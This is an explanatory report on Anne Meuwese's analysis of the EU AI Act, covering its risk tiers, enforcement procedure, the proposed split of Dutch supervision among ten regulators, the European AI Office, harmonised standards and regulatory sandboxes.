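# Anne Meuwese on enforcing the EU AI Act and organising national supervision

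## Meuwese's work and what the AI Act leaves to member states

Anne Meuwese is Professor of Public Law and Governance of Artificial Intelligence at Leiden University in the Netherlands. She works on governments' use of AI and on European regulation of AI. According to her Leiden University staff profile, *Anne Meuwese*, she has held the chair since 2020 and was previously Professor of European and Comparative Public Law at Tilburg University, from 2013. Her doctoral thesis (Leiden, 2008) was about impact assessment in EU lawmaking, which is how the EU institutions estimate the effects of a law before they adopt it. With Johan Wolswinkel, Professor of Administrative Law at Tilburg, she has written about the EU's AI Act from the start, in a blog post in April 2021, an article on the European Commission's proposal in 2022 and a longer analysis of the final text in 2024. Since January 2026 she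 has also led a research project with Francien Dechesne, which Leiden University says is about how the groups that have to work with the Act interpret its norms while there are no court rulings to go by.

### The Act in outline

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, lays down harmonised rules for AI systems in the EU. As a regulation, it binds companies and authorities in every member state directly, without first being turned into national law. Most of its duties fall on the provider, the party that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Fewer duties fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own responsibility. For example, a company that sells CV-screening software is a provider, and an employer that uses it to screen applications is a deployer. Anyone, including a deployer, takes over the provider's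 duties if they put their own name on a high-risk system already on the market, change it substantially, or repurpose a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

The duties are heavier where the risk is higher. Article 5 bans some practices, such as certain forms of social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet. The Commission proposed four bans in 2021, and the 2024 text had eight. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, added two more, on AI that produces realistic intimate images of people without their consent and on AI that produces child sexual abuse material.

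The tier below the bans covers high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs outside certification under EU law, such as a lift or a toy, or if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, which covers fields like education, employment, law enforcement and migration. An Annex III system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data, logging and human oversight. Before putting a system on the market, they must also complete a conformity assessment, which checks it against those requirements.

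Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to transparency duties, which require that people can find out they are dealing with AI. Everything else is low-risk and mostly free of specific obligations. Late in the negotiations, the EU legislature added a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

Most of the AI Act's text concerns high-risk systems, although they probably make up a minority of the market. Meuwese and Wolswinkel (2024), in *De Europese AI-verordening*, cite a Commission estimate that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems are high-risk and a sample by the organisation Applied AI in which 18 per cent were.

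Their article gives August 2026 as the date for most of the substantive rules. That is now out of date for the high-risk category:

| Rules | Date in the 2024 text | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged; the two new bans apply from 2 December 2026 |
| National authorities, penalties, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
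| At least one national regulatory sandbox | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems that are on the market before those last two dates stay outside the Act until someone significantly changes their design. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities were late.

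### A product law for something that is not quite a product

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power. Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives it that power for personal data, but there is no equivalent for AI. The legislature therefore relied on Article 114, which allows it to harmonise rules for the internal market. Meuwese and Wolswinkel think this explains much of the Act's design. Using internal-market law led the legislature to product-safety law, which they call a "second best" choice, and left it without a good answer to critics who pointed out that an AI system is not a product in the classic sense.

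Product-safety law assumes that a manufacturer finishes a product, checks it against the legal requirements and then sells it. This suits products such as lifts, but with AI, one company may train a model, a second fine-tune it and a third build it into software that a fourth uses in ways the first never saw. The legislature tried to accommodate this by spreading duties along the "AI value chain", a term the Act uses but does not define.

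It also added provisions that have little to do with product safety. Meuwese and Wolswinkel list a duty to make staff "AI literate", a right for individuals to complain, a right to an explanation of certain decisions, and more duties for deployers generally. In their view, these are in the style of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which starts from the person affected. The provisions also shift the focus from selling AI to using it. Meuwese and Wolswinkel conclude that the Act is reaching the limits of what a product-safety framework can cover.

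Of these examples, the deployer duties support the argument best, because an obligation on a public body to assess the effects on fundamental rights before it starts using a system is hard to describe as a product safety rule. The complaint right is weaker than the comparison with the GDPR suggests. Article 85, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lets any person or company with grounds to suspect an infringement complain, and the authority takes the complaint into account in its market surveillance. Nothing in the article itself entitles the complainant to a decision, so a complaint works more like a tip-off than a personal remedy. The 2026 amendments also softened the literacy duty, so providers and deployers now only have to take measures that support AI literacy and need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

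The article's subtitle translates as "more complex than a pyramid". People usually draw the Act as a pyramid, with the bans at the top and the low-risk systems at the base. In 2022 the two authors predicted that the Commission's proposal would become law with this shape intact, and in 2024 they joke that they should have bet on it. By the end of the same article, however, they have withdrawn much of that claim. They write that only the bans still form a sharply bounded category, while the other categories overlap and the chapter on general-purpose models extends across the whole structure.

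Several layers of the Act can apply to the same product, so falling under one does not exempt a company from the others. In a recruitment chatbot, for example, the underlying model falls under the chapter on general-purpose models, the screening of applicants may be high-risk, and the chat window triggers the transparency duties.

This matters to the authors because product-safety law had one clear advantage, which was that it would put the burden on industry in a form industry knew how to handle. They think that advantage is now in doubt. They also expect some organisations to do more than the law requires, as happened under the GDPR, and others to avoid AI because they cannot tell what being a deployer will involve. They offer no data for the second prediction.

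### From suspicion to fine

Working out which norms apply is complex, but the procedure for enforcing them is much more uniform. According to a recital in the Act, reproduced on the EU law site Springlex, the same procedure applies to high-risk systems, prohibited systems and breaches of the transparency rules, wherever they present a risk. The market surveillance authority, the national body that checks AI systems against the Act, runs this procedure. Regulation 2019/1020, the general EU regulation on market surveillance of products, supplies the background rules.

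Suppose a call centre uses software that infers its employees' emotions from their voices, and this use falls under the ban on emotion recognition at work. An employee can complain to the authority under Article 85, and the authority can also open an investigation on its own initiative. Under Article 79, it needs "sufficient reason" to consider that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A complainant needs only grounds to suspect an infringement, which is a different test, so a complaint does not automatically lead to an investigation.

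If the threshold is met, the authority must evaluate the system against all the obligations that apply to it, with particular attention to vulnerable groups. If it finds a risk to fundamental rights, it must inform the bodies that protect those rights and cooperate with them. Operators, a term that includes providers and deployers, must cooperate too.

When the authority finds a breach during the evaluation, it orders the operator to correct the system, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The European Commission's *Article 79* lets the authority set the deadline, up to 15 working days, or less if the EU law for that type of product prescribes a shorter period. An operator who has sold the same system in other member states must fix it there as well. If the breach extends beyond the country, the authority must tell the Commission and the other member states.

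If the operator does not do enough in time, the authority restricts or bans the system on its own market, or has it withdrawn or recalled. Other national authorities and the Commission then have three months to object to these provisional measures, or 30 days if the case concerns a prohibited practice, as in the call centre. If nobody objects, the measures count as justified, and the authorities in the other member states must ensure that appropriate restrictions apply on their markets too.

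Fines come under a separate provision, Article 99, and punish the infringement, whereas the other measures deal with the system. Member states write their own rules on penalties, within ceilings set in the Act, and may include warnings and other non-monetary measures. Meuwese and Wolswinkel expect the market surveillance authority will usually be involved in imposing fines, but the Act leaves this to national law. Until December 2027 no authority can hold a provider to the high-risk requirements, so for now the procedure can be used mainly to enforce the bans and the transparency duties.

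Under Article 28, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *EU AI Act Member States responsibilities infographic* (2024) summarises it, the notifying authority assesses, designates and monitors the bodies that carry out conformity assessments, and a country may give this task to its national accreditation body. The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states of the bodies it has approved. Its work matters only for high-risk systems that need an outside assessment. Providers of most Annex III systems may do the assessment themselves, and only biometric systems in that annex can require an outside body.

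The two roles overlap in one respect, in that the market surveillance authority can itself certify certain high-risk systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities.

Every member state must have at least one authority of each kind. Meuwese and Wolswinkel's footnote cites Article 69 for this duty, but the duty is in Article 70, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Act* shows. Article 69 covers member states' access to a panel of scientific experts.

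### Who sets the norms and who enforces them

In the 2024 article, Meuwese and Wolswinkel write that national lawmakers have a largely following role in setting norms, while national bodies have a larger role in enforcement.

The AI Act's treaty basis is the internal market, which would not stay open if 27 countries could each add their own conditions. The first recital therefore rules out national restrictions on developing, marketing or using AI systems unless the Act expressly allows them. Much of the remaining detail is left to European standards bodies, where governments are at best one participant among several.

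According to the article, an early draft of the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, would have required every party to be able to ban certain AI applications under its own law. EU member states could not have promised that, because the Act is mostly based on full harmonisation. Under the final convention, parties only have to assess whether a ban is needed.

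Still, the authors find several places where national lawmakers can set their own norms. Defence and national security fall outside the Act. Article 2(11) lets countries keep or introduce rules that better protect employees when employers use AI. Article 26(3) leaves intact the other duties that national law places on deployers of high-risk systems, so a country can add to them as long as it respects the rest of EU law. Article 5(5) lets each country decide whether its police may use real-time facial recognition and similar biometric identification in public places, fully or partly, within the limits of the Act's exceptions to the ban. Whether the police may scan a crowd is one of the most basic norms in this field, and neighbouring countries can decide it differently.

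The Act harmonises the transparency duties for low-risk systems such as chatbots. Meuwese and Wolswinkel note that this leaves open whether a member state may attach other duties to such systems. One could argue that member states remain free to regulate what the Act does not. The first recital supports the opposite view, since an extra national duty may well restrict the use of AI without the Act's express permission. But a recital helps to interpret a law and is not binding by itself. Meuwese and Wolswinkel do not choose between the two readings, and the question will probably stay open until someone brings a case.

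The distinction therefore holds up well for providers, whose duties appear to the authors to be fully harmonised, but less well for employers, deployers, the police and others who use AI, because national law can still change what they are allowed or required to do. This fits the authors' point that the Act has gradually shifted from regulating the sale of AI to regulating its use, though they do not connect the two.

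The second half of the claim also needs qualification. Member states pick the authorities and write the penalty rules, and their inspectors handle the cases. But other countries or the Commission can object to a national measure, and since the 2026 amendments the European AI Office alone supervises the providers of some systems, including many that run on the provider's own general-purpose model. The larger role also depends on member states taking it up. The rules on national authorities have applied since August 2025, yet the Dutch bill that designates the supervisors only went out for consultation on 20 April 2026.

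## Dividing supervision among Dutch regulators

When the AI Act became final in 2024, the Netherlands had not yet decided which body would supervise compliance. Meuwese and Wolswinkel thought the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch Data Protection Authority, had the best credentials to be market surveillance authority, because it already presented itself as the coordinating supervisor for algorithms and AI. They expected other regulators to keep a role, especially where AI is a safety component of a lift, a toy or another product that sectoral inspectors already check. They were forecasting the outcome and did not argue that the AP ought to get the job, or that one regulator would do it better than several.

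According to a footnote to the forecast, the Netherlands pressed during the negotiations for the Act to use the plural "market surveillance authorities". This came up at a technical briefing for a parliamentary committee in May 2024. So the Dutch government apparently wanted the option of several supervisors before the text was final.

### From advice to draft bill

The government asked two regulators, the AP and the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI, the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure), how to organise the supervision. The RDI chaired a working group on AI supervision. The two regulators based their first interim advice on workshops with many of the regulators involved. On 11 June 2024 the AP published an announcement about their work, whose title translates as "Supervision of AI systems requires cooperation and must be arranged quickly".

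The final advice, RDI's *Eindadvies Inrichting AI toezicht Nederland* (2024), followed on 7 November 2024. In it, the two regulators set out the main division of roles and powers as a basis for legislation. They also wanted each regulator to receive money to start preparing while the ministries were still drafting the legislation, because the Act was already in force and had hard deadlines.

The Netherlands missed the August 2025 deadline for designating its authorities. The cabinet announced its choice on 20 April 2026 in a letter to parliament from the state secretary for economic affairs, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026). The cabinet had adopted most of the regulators' advice. It had also accepted that the law would probably be late, because it preferred to design the supervision carefully.

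The AI Act's duties apply directly, but the designated authorities get their formal task and powers under the Act only when the delayed Dutch law enters into force. The call centre that infers its employees' emotions from their voices is already violating the Act's ban on that practice. Under the cabinet's plan, the AP would enforce the ban, but it cannot use the Act's own procedure against the company until the law is in force. It could still act under the GDPR if the software processes personal data unlawfully. Other regulators also have existing powers that partly fill the gap. The consumer authority ACM, for example, can already intervene when a company uses algorithms to mislead consumers.

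The consultation on the draft Implementation Act, the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, ran until 1 June 2026, according to Digital Government's *Consultation on AI Act implementation bill now open* (2026). The ministry's Directie Digitale Economie expected to bring a revised version to the cabinet around the summer, after which the Council of State, the government's legal adviser, would review it. As of December 2026 it is unclear whether the bill has reached the Council. After the review, and only once the whole plan has funding, the cabinet will submit the bill to parliament, where both houses must approve it.

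Meuwese wrote about the draft in *Het conceptvoorstel voor een Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening in consultatie* (2026), an article in RegelMaat, a Dutch journal on legislation. The arguments in the rest of this section for and against the design come from the government, a financial regulator and members of parliament.

### The ten authorities

The cabinet proposes ten market surveillance authorities. Each would supervise the development, sale and use of AI systems within its own field.

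| Authority | Proposed field |
|---|---|
| AP (data protection) | Almost all the bans; most of the sensitive fields in Annex III, including biometrics, education, employment, public benefits, policing and migration; transparency duties outside finance |
| AFM (financial markets) | Manipulation and exploitation of vulnerable people by financial institutions; credit scoring and insurance pricing, shared with DNB; transparency duties in finance |
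| DNB (central bank) | Credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance at the institutions it licenses |
| RDI (digital infrastructure) | Part of critical infrastructure; radio equipment |
| ILT (environment and transport) | Part of critical infrastructure; pleasure craft; cableways |
| NVWA (food and consumer products) | Toys; gas appliances; machines and protective equipment for consumers |
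| NLA (labour) | Lifts; pressure equipment; equipment for explosive atmospheres; machines and protective equipment for professionals |
| IGJ (health care) | Medical devices, including in-vitro diagnostics |
| Procurator General at the Supreme Court | AI in the administration of justice at most courts |
| President of the Administrative Jurisdiction Division, Council of State | AI in that division's own judicial work |

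The product rows may still change, because the European Parliament and Council's Digital Omnibus also amended the EU's machinery regulation after the cabinet drew up its list.

The plan involves ten authorities but gives much of the work to the AP. The letter splits the sensitive fields of Annex III into twelve lines, and the AP is the only supervisor on eight of them and shares two more. It would also supervise nearly all the bans, making it by far the most important AI supervisor in the country. Meuwese and Wolswinkel's forecast therefore looks right about both the AP and the product inspectors, who keep their products. The part about the inspectors was easier to predict, because for regulated products and financial institutions the AI Act itself indicates which existing regulator should supervise. A country needs reasons to do otherwise, and the cabinet saw none.

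The cabinet wants AI Act supervision within the AP to be independent of GDPR supervision and equal to it in rank. One board member would speak for AI Act supervision, and decisions under the Act would need that member's consent. The letter does not give a reason, but the most natural reading is that this is meant to stop the AP from treating the AI Act as an extension of privacy law.

The AP and RDI would jointly coordinate the ten regulators. They would promote a single interpretation of the Act, help regulators share good practice and make joint investigations possible. The RDI would also be the single point of contact that Article 70 requires, for the European Commission and for anyone in the Netherlands with a question about supervision.

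The letter and the bill differ on some points. The bill makes the Minister of Economic Affairs and Climate the contact point, but this is probably only a matter of legal form, because the RDI belongs to that ministry. A more substantive difference is that the letter assigns supervision of transparency duties in finance to both DNB and the AFM, while the bill leaves DNB out. The bill also names only seven of the ten authorities, counting the ministers responsible for the RDI and the ILT. The other three, the NVWA, NLA and IGJ, are included through the product laws they already enforce.

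As a result, inspectors' powers would differ. The third chapter of the bill would let them use a false identity to get access to an AI system where their work requires it, and enter a home without the occupant's consent if an examining judge agrees. The authorities could impose fines up to the Act's ceilings and charge the costs of supervision to the company concerned. But that chapter largely excludes high-risk AI in regulated products, so inspectors there would have to rely on the powers in existing product law, which may be wider or narrower.

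### A bank and a doll

Suppose a bank uses AI to decide whether a customer can have a loan. Credit scoring is on the Annex III list, so the high-risk requirements apply from December 2027. DNB licenses the bank, so DNB would supervise the scoring system. The AFM would supervise the same system at a lender with an AFM licence, and the AP would supervise it at a company outside the financial sector, which might use it to decide who may pay in instalments.

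If the bank's customers apply through a chatbot, the AFM supervises the duty to tell them that they are talking to AI, even at a bank. It also supervises the ban on AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities. The AP remains responsible for the personal data in the application. Three regulators can therefore be involved in one loan, two of them under the AI Act.

The bill lists the AFM, DNB and the AP together for credit scoring and leaves it to a later ministerial regulation to assign categories of operators to each. Until the minister adopts that regulation, a software company that sold the bank its scoring model cannot be sure which of the three will supervise it.

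The toy seems a simpler case. If an AI component keeps a motorised doll from trapping a child's fingers, and the doll needs outside certification under toy safety law, the component is high-risk and the NVWA supervises it. The NVWA already inspects toys, so the manufacturer keeps the same inspector. An independent body must first certify the doll, and the Minister of Health, Welfare and Sport continues to designate such bodies for toys. These high-risk rules apply only from August 2028.

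But a doll with AI in it will probably also talk, and the transparency duty for chatbots, which the AP supervises, would then apply. The AP would also handle the case if the doll exploited a child's age to cause harm, which could fall under the bans. A doll with a wireless connection may also count as radio equipment, which the RDI supervises. The cabinet followed the existing division of products partly to stop several regulators from supervising the same product. That works for the safety component but less well for the doll as a whole, because the AI Act regulates what a system does to people as well as how safe it is.

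### The case for existing regulators

The cabinet argues for using existing regulators because companies can keep dealing with an inspector they know, even when the subject is AI, and regulators can build on their expertise and powers. Where no suitable regulator exists, the cabinet prefers to give the work to the AP, because otherwise several sector regulators would each need a wider mandate and new expertise in AI and market surveillance. It adds that the AP would still need to make agreements with sector regulators, since judging an AI system takes knowledge of the setting in which people use it.

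The first part of this reasoning favours specialists in the sector, but the second favours concentrating specialists in AI. How much weight each deserves depends on whether supervising a credit model is more like supervising credit or supervising software.

In its *Uitvoeringstoets inzake Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening* (2026), an assessment of whether it can carry out the bill, the AFM told the finance minister that it can hardly use its existing product supervision for high-risk credit models. It has to build new expertise in testing for bias, explainability and documentation. The norms are also more detailed than the broad standards it is used to, such as "controlled business operations", and approving test plans in advance is new to it. Its knowledge of lenders and their customers is still useful, but the assessment gives the cabinet little support, because using an existing regulator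 saves less than one might assume.

### The AFM's objection

The AFM supports much of the bill and considers it workable under certain conditions. It mainly objects to the split with DNB. Under the Dutch "twin peaks" model of financial supervision, DNB supervises the soundness of financial institutions and the AFM supervises their conduct, including how they treat customers, so a bank answers to both. For high-risk AI, the bill would instead divide the work largely by licence, so DNB alone would supervise a bank's credit scoring.

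The AFM thinks this fits neither the twin peaks model nor the purpose of the AI Act. The Act protects fundamental rights, which the AFM takes to include consumer protection, and protecting individual customers is the AFM's job. It wants both regulators to supervise the bans and the high-risk requirements, each within its own role.

It gives an example of the trouble a split can cause. The AFM might find that a bank has broken a transparency rule or a ban, and the cause might lie in the AI system, which DNB supervises. The two would also have to agree on whether an application falls under the Act and whether it is high-risk. Because some mortgage and consumer lenders have a DNB licence and others an AFM licence, two regulators would apply the same credit-scoring norm to competing firms.

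The weakness is real, but the AFM's remedy would not reduce the number of regulators and would add one at a bank, where the AFM and DNB would both examine the same credit model. The benefit is that a regulator responsible for protecting customers would see the model. This is a good argument when the system decides who gets a loan, but the remedy conflicts with the cabinet's wish to give each organisation a single familiar inspector. The AFM is also arguing for a larger mandate for itself, so it would be useful to have DNB's view as well.

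The AFM's other conditions apply however supervision is split. It wants a cooperation protocol with DNB, and expects to need one with the AP, the RDI and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights too. It also points out that the bill contains no power to publish warnings, measures and sanctions. The AFM has this power under financial law and has found that publication makes supervision much more effective.

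### Questions from parliament

Five parties put questions to the state secretary in the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), the lower house's written response to the letter. The VVD made the sharpest point about the reasoning, arguing that the cabinet had explained how it would spread supervision over ten authorities but had not shown why it should.

Several parties also asked how the cabinet would keep ten regulators from interpreting the Act differently. D66 asked which instruments the AP and RDI would have to promote a uniform approach, and suggested joint guidelines and enforcement frameworks. JA21 asked how the AP and RDI could enforce coordination, who would lead when powers overlap and who would settle disputes. The CDA asked how companies and citizens would know where to go.

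The document contains only the questions, which the state secretary had not yet answered. The April letter already addresses some of the questions. It names the RDI as a contact point, which at least partly answers the CDA, and sets out the coordinating tasks of the AP and RDI. It does little to answer JA21, because it describes coordination only as sharing knowledge and working together and mentions no power to bind the other regulators. If DNB and the AFM read the definition of an AI system differently, nothing in the letter lets the AP or the RDI decide between them. A court could eventually do so, but until then companies would have to deal with both readings.

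Every party except the VVD also asked about money and expertise. PRO thought it unrealistic to expect the new tasks not to raise costs, and asked whether the AP would have to choose between its duties. The cabinet had left open whether regulators would need extra money or would have to set new priorities within their existing budgets.

Later figures make the second option look difficult for the AP. *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* (Monterie, 2026) reports from the national budget that the AP has 56.8 million euros for 2027, 3.1 million less than in 2026. This figure covers the whole organisation, so it does not show how much the AP will spend on AI, but the AP would be taking on most of a new law while its total budget shrinks.

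The AFM is in a slightly better position. It had budgeted four full-time posts for the AI Act in 2025–2028 and now considers that too few. It licenses about 6,600 firms and would also have to check some 340 banks, insurers and pension funds for compliance with the transparency rules and certain bans. Most of the 6,600 are advisers and intermediaries, and only about 145 provide consumer credit or mortgages, which narrows the high-risk work. The AFM does not know how many of these firms use AI that falls under the Act. It plans to find the extra staff within its current budget and to review the costs in the third quarter of 2027, shortly before the high-risk rules start to apply.

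### Other member states

D66 also asked how the Dutch design compares with choices elsewhere, and how the government would prevent confusion for organisations that work across borders. Spain created a dedicated agency, the Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA), and adopted its statute by Royal Decree 729/2023, before the AI Act was final. Ireland chose in 2025 to spread the work over existing sector regulators instead, as the Netherlands proposes to do.

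A dedicated agency can gather scarce specialists in one place, and it has no older task, such as privacy, that takes up their time. But it has to build knowledge of schools, employers and hospitals from nothing. It also cannot easily take over all supervision, because the AI Act's preference for existing regulators in product safety and finance applies in Spain too. The Dutch plan is closer to the Spanish model than one might expect from a plan with ten regulators, with the AP as the central agency. The main difference is that the AP would have to do this work while also supervising the GDPR.

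## The European AI Office, technical standards and regulatory sandboxes

Other bodies will have decided much of what a Dutch regulator enforces, whichever regulator inspects a bank's credit model or a talking doll. Since the 2026 amendments, Dutch regulators also have no power over the providers of some AI systems.

### The EU bodies

Meuwese and Wolswinkel describe four bodies that the AI Act created at EU level. The European AI Office is part of the European Commission, which alone supervises general-purpose AI models. The AI Board has one representative per member state and advises the Commission and the member states on applying the Act consistently. The third body is an advisory forum of companies, civil society and academics, and the fourth is a scientific panel of independent experts that supports enforcement. Member states may have to pay for the panel's advice.

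The Board has started to deal with practical enforcement. According to *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026), the Board's agenda for 17 September 2026 included enforcement priorities, recent AI incidents and cooperation between market surveillance authorities. But its role is advisory, so it does not decide disputes between national authorities.

The Commission settles disputes between national authorities over measures against AI systems. If the Dutch data protection authority (AP) orders a call centre's emotion-recognition software off the Dutch market, for example, and the Irish authority objects that the software does not infer emotions, Article 81 of the AI Act requires the Commission to consult the AP and the company and decide whether the Dutch measure is justified. It has 60 days from the AP's notification if the case concerns a prohibited practice, and six months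 otherwise. If the Commission finds the measure justified, the other member states must restrict the software too; otherwise, the Netherlands must withdraw the measure.

### What moved to the AI Office in 2026

In the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council of the EU (2026) gave the AI Office exclusive power over the providers of certain AI systems. The most important are systems such as ChatGPT, where the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, as defined in the EU's Digital Services Act. The change has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

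Some systems stay with national supervisors even if one company made both the model and the system:

- AI related to products that fall under EU product law, such as toys and lifts
- AI in critical infrastructure
- AI for the administration of justice
- certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide themselves

Two companies might sell CV-screening software to Dutch employers, one using its own general-purpose model and the other using a model licensed from someone else. The AI Office supervises the first company, while the AP would supervise the second, although both products do the same job and must meet the same requirements. The AP would also supervise the employers that use either product, because the AI Office has power over deployers only within the provider's own corporate group.

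The European Parliament and Council justify the change by pointing to the reach of these systems and the need for consistency. The Commission already supervises the underlying models and has enforcement powers over large platforms under the Digital Services Act. The change makes sense for providers, but it splits responsibility for a single system. If the AP finds that an employer's software rejects women more often than men, the cause may be in a product that only the AI Office can order the provider to change.

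The AP would then have to send the AI Office a reasoned request through the Dutch contact point, setting out the facts and the rules it thinks the provider has broken. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request, but it can decline to act. It has up to four months to tell the Dutch authorities what it intends to do and, if it declines, why.

The AI Office must also notify the national authority before it bans or withdraws a system on that country's market. The national authority must assist when an investigation involves access to a public body's data or AI system. Providers report serious incidents with these high-risk systems to the AI Office, which passes the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a provider's legal representative is in Dublin, the AI Office informs the Irish authority, even if the incident happened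 in Rotterdam.

### Standards as the real harmonisation

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are general. Article 10, for instance, requires training data to be as free of errors as possible but gives no method for measuring this. Technical standards supply the detail, and two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them at the Commission's request. Companies, consumer organisations and other interest groups take part. Once a standard becomes a harmonised standard, a system that meets it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act.

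Meuwese and Wolswinkel argue that the real harmonisation takes place when standards bodies write the technical standards. In their view, the legislature relied on these bodies to win industry's support for regulating a complicated and fast-moving technology. The downside is that member states may have even less influence. They also cite a description of the process as the privatisation of AI regulation.

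The argument is strong for high-risk systems, even though standards are voluntary. A provider that ignores them must show compliance another way, and an inspector who wants to act against a system that meets them must first rebut the presumption that it complies. Standards can also determine who checks a system, since a provider of biometric AI needs an outside assessment if there are no harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Standards matter much less for the bans and transparency duties.

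According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews the content of each standard that private bodies write and lists it in the EU's Official Journal only if it accurately reflects the law. Without that listing, a standard gives no presumption of conformity. This is a real public check, but the Commission carries it out, so it does little to restore member states' influence.

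Meuwese and Wolswinkel see two ways for member states to influence technical standards. Governments can encourage public authorities, including market surveillance authorities, to help write them. A member state that thinks a finished standard falls short of the legal requirements can also notify the Commission and explain why in detail.

A country has little control over technical standards, whether its regulator joins a standards committee or the country objects to a finished standard. The regulator is only one participant on a committee, and the work takes staff it may not have. An objection may have more influence, but the Commission decides how to respond.

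### One harmonised standard so far

When the two authors wrote their article, the first standards were due in spring 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a later one. By October 2026 the Act had one harmonised standard and the rest were still in development, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service updated that month.

That standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, so it deals more with how a provider organises its work than with the system it sells. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert dates its status as a harmonised standard to 14 October. The draft standard on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for comment only in May 2026, so providers may have little time to work with the finished text before the first high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

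To speed up their work, the standards bodies announced in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that they would skip the final vote on a draft if the consultation on it, known as the enquiry, was positive. They would address any comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. They called the measure exceptional and temporary, and stressed that the enquiry stays open to all national members and stakeholders. The law firm CMS reports that the standards bodies also set up a smaller group to finish the most delayed drafts, and that several members of the technical committee warned that the measures could undermine consensus.

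The fast track also narrows the first of Meuwese and Wolswinkel's openings. If the AP points out a weakness in a draft during the enquiry and the draft passes anyway, its comment can improve only the second edition, though the first could already give providers the presumption of conformity. To influence the first edition, a regulator now has to be involved while the committee is still drafting.

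In July 2025 a non-governmental organisation complained that the Commission was doing too little to ensure that the private bodies developing AI standards work in a transparent, inclusive and accountable way. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps. She still asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, 2026).

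The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It points companies to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

### A sandbox or a help desk

A regulatory sandbox should give companies some certainty before they put a system on the market. Under the amended Article 57, a provider and an authority agree on a plan to develop, train or test an innovative system for a limited time, with safeguards. The plan can include trials in real conditions. Member states may also set up a sandbox jointly.

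In 2024 the AP, the RDI and the Ministry of Economic Affairs were preparing and testing a Dutch sandbox. Meuwese and Wolswinkel noticed that people in the Netherlands saw it mainly as a desk for resolving compliance questions and less as a place to try out innovative systems. They find the official Dutch term (roughly "test environment for regulation") a little unfortunate, but are not sure that it explains this emphasis. Their source is an AP report from summer 2024, so the observation applies to the early plans.

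A start-up that wants to sell software for ranking job applicants can learn from a help desk that the product is high-risk and which documents it needs. In a sandbox, the start-up could also test the software on real applications under supervision and find out whether it ranks some groups unfairly.

Companies facing an unfamiliar law probably need a help desk, and the Act already lets national authorities give guidance and advice, especially to smaller companies, without a sandbox. A sandbox used only to answer questions would add little and would fit poorly with the amended Article 57, which is about developing and testing systems.

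According to Meuwese and Wolswinkel, the Netherlands helped start the debate that led the legislature to allow real-world tests of high-risk systems outside sandboxes, under strict conditions. The 2026 amendments extended this option to AI in many regulated products.

EU rules limit how much a country can decide about its own sandbox. The Commission must set common rules on how sandboxes operate and who governs them, and data protection authorities must be involved when a system processes personal data. The AI Office may open an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller companies. National sandboxes remain available for systems under national supervision.

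### Doing too much or avoiding AI

Meuwese and Wolswinkel wrote in 2024 that the Act would not immediately give Dutch developers and users legal certainty, because so much depended on guidelines, standards and codes of practice that did not exist yet, and because the definition of an AI system was unclear. They predict over-compliance and avoidance of AI, which they think a "better safe than sorry" attitude to this uncertainty could produce.

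A hospital that does not know whether its shift-planning software is high-risk might treat it as high-risk anyway and spend money on procedures that the law does not require. Or it might go back to a spreadsheet, even if the software was harmless and produced fairer rosters.

The delay of the high-risk rules gives such organisations more time but also prolongs the uncertainty. Finished standards would solve only part of the problem, since they mainly cover how providers should build and document a system. The hospital is a deployer, so it probably needs guidelines and clear answers from its supervisor more than a technical standard.

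Meuwese's current research could help show whether the warning was right. According to Leiden University, she and Francien Dechesne have funding from the Dutch Research Council to study how stakeholders interpret the Act before the courts do, in a project called *The Artificial Intelligence Act in Action* (AIAction).

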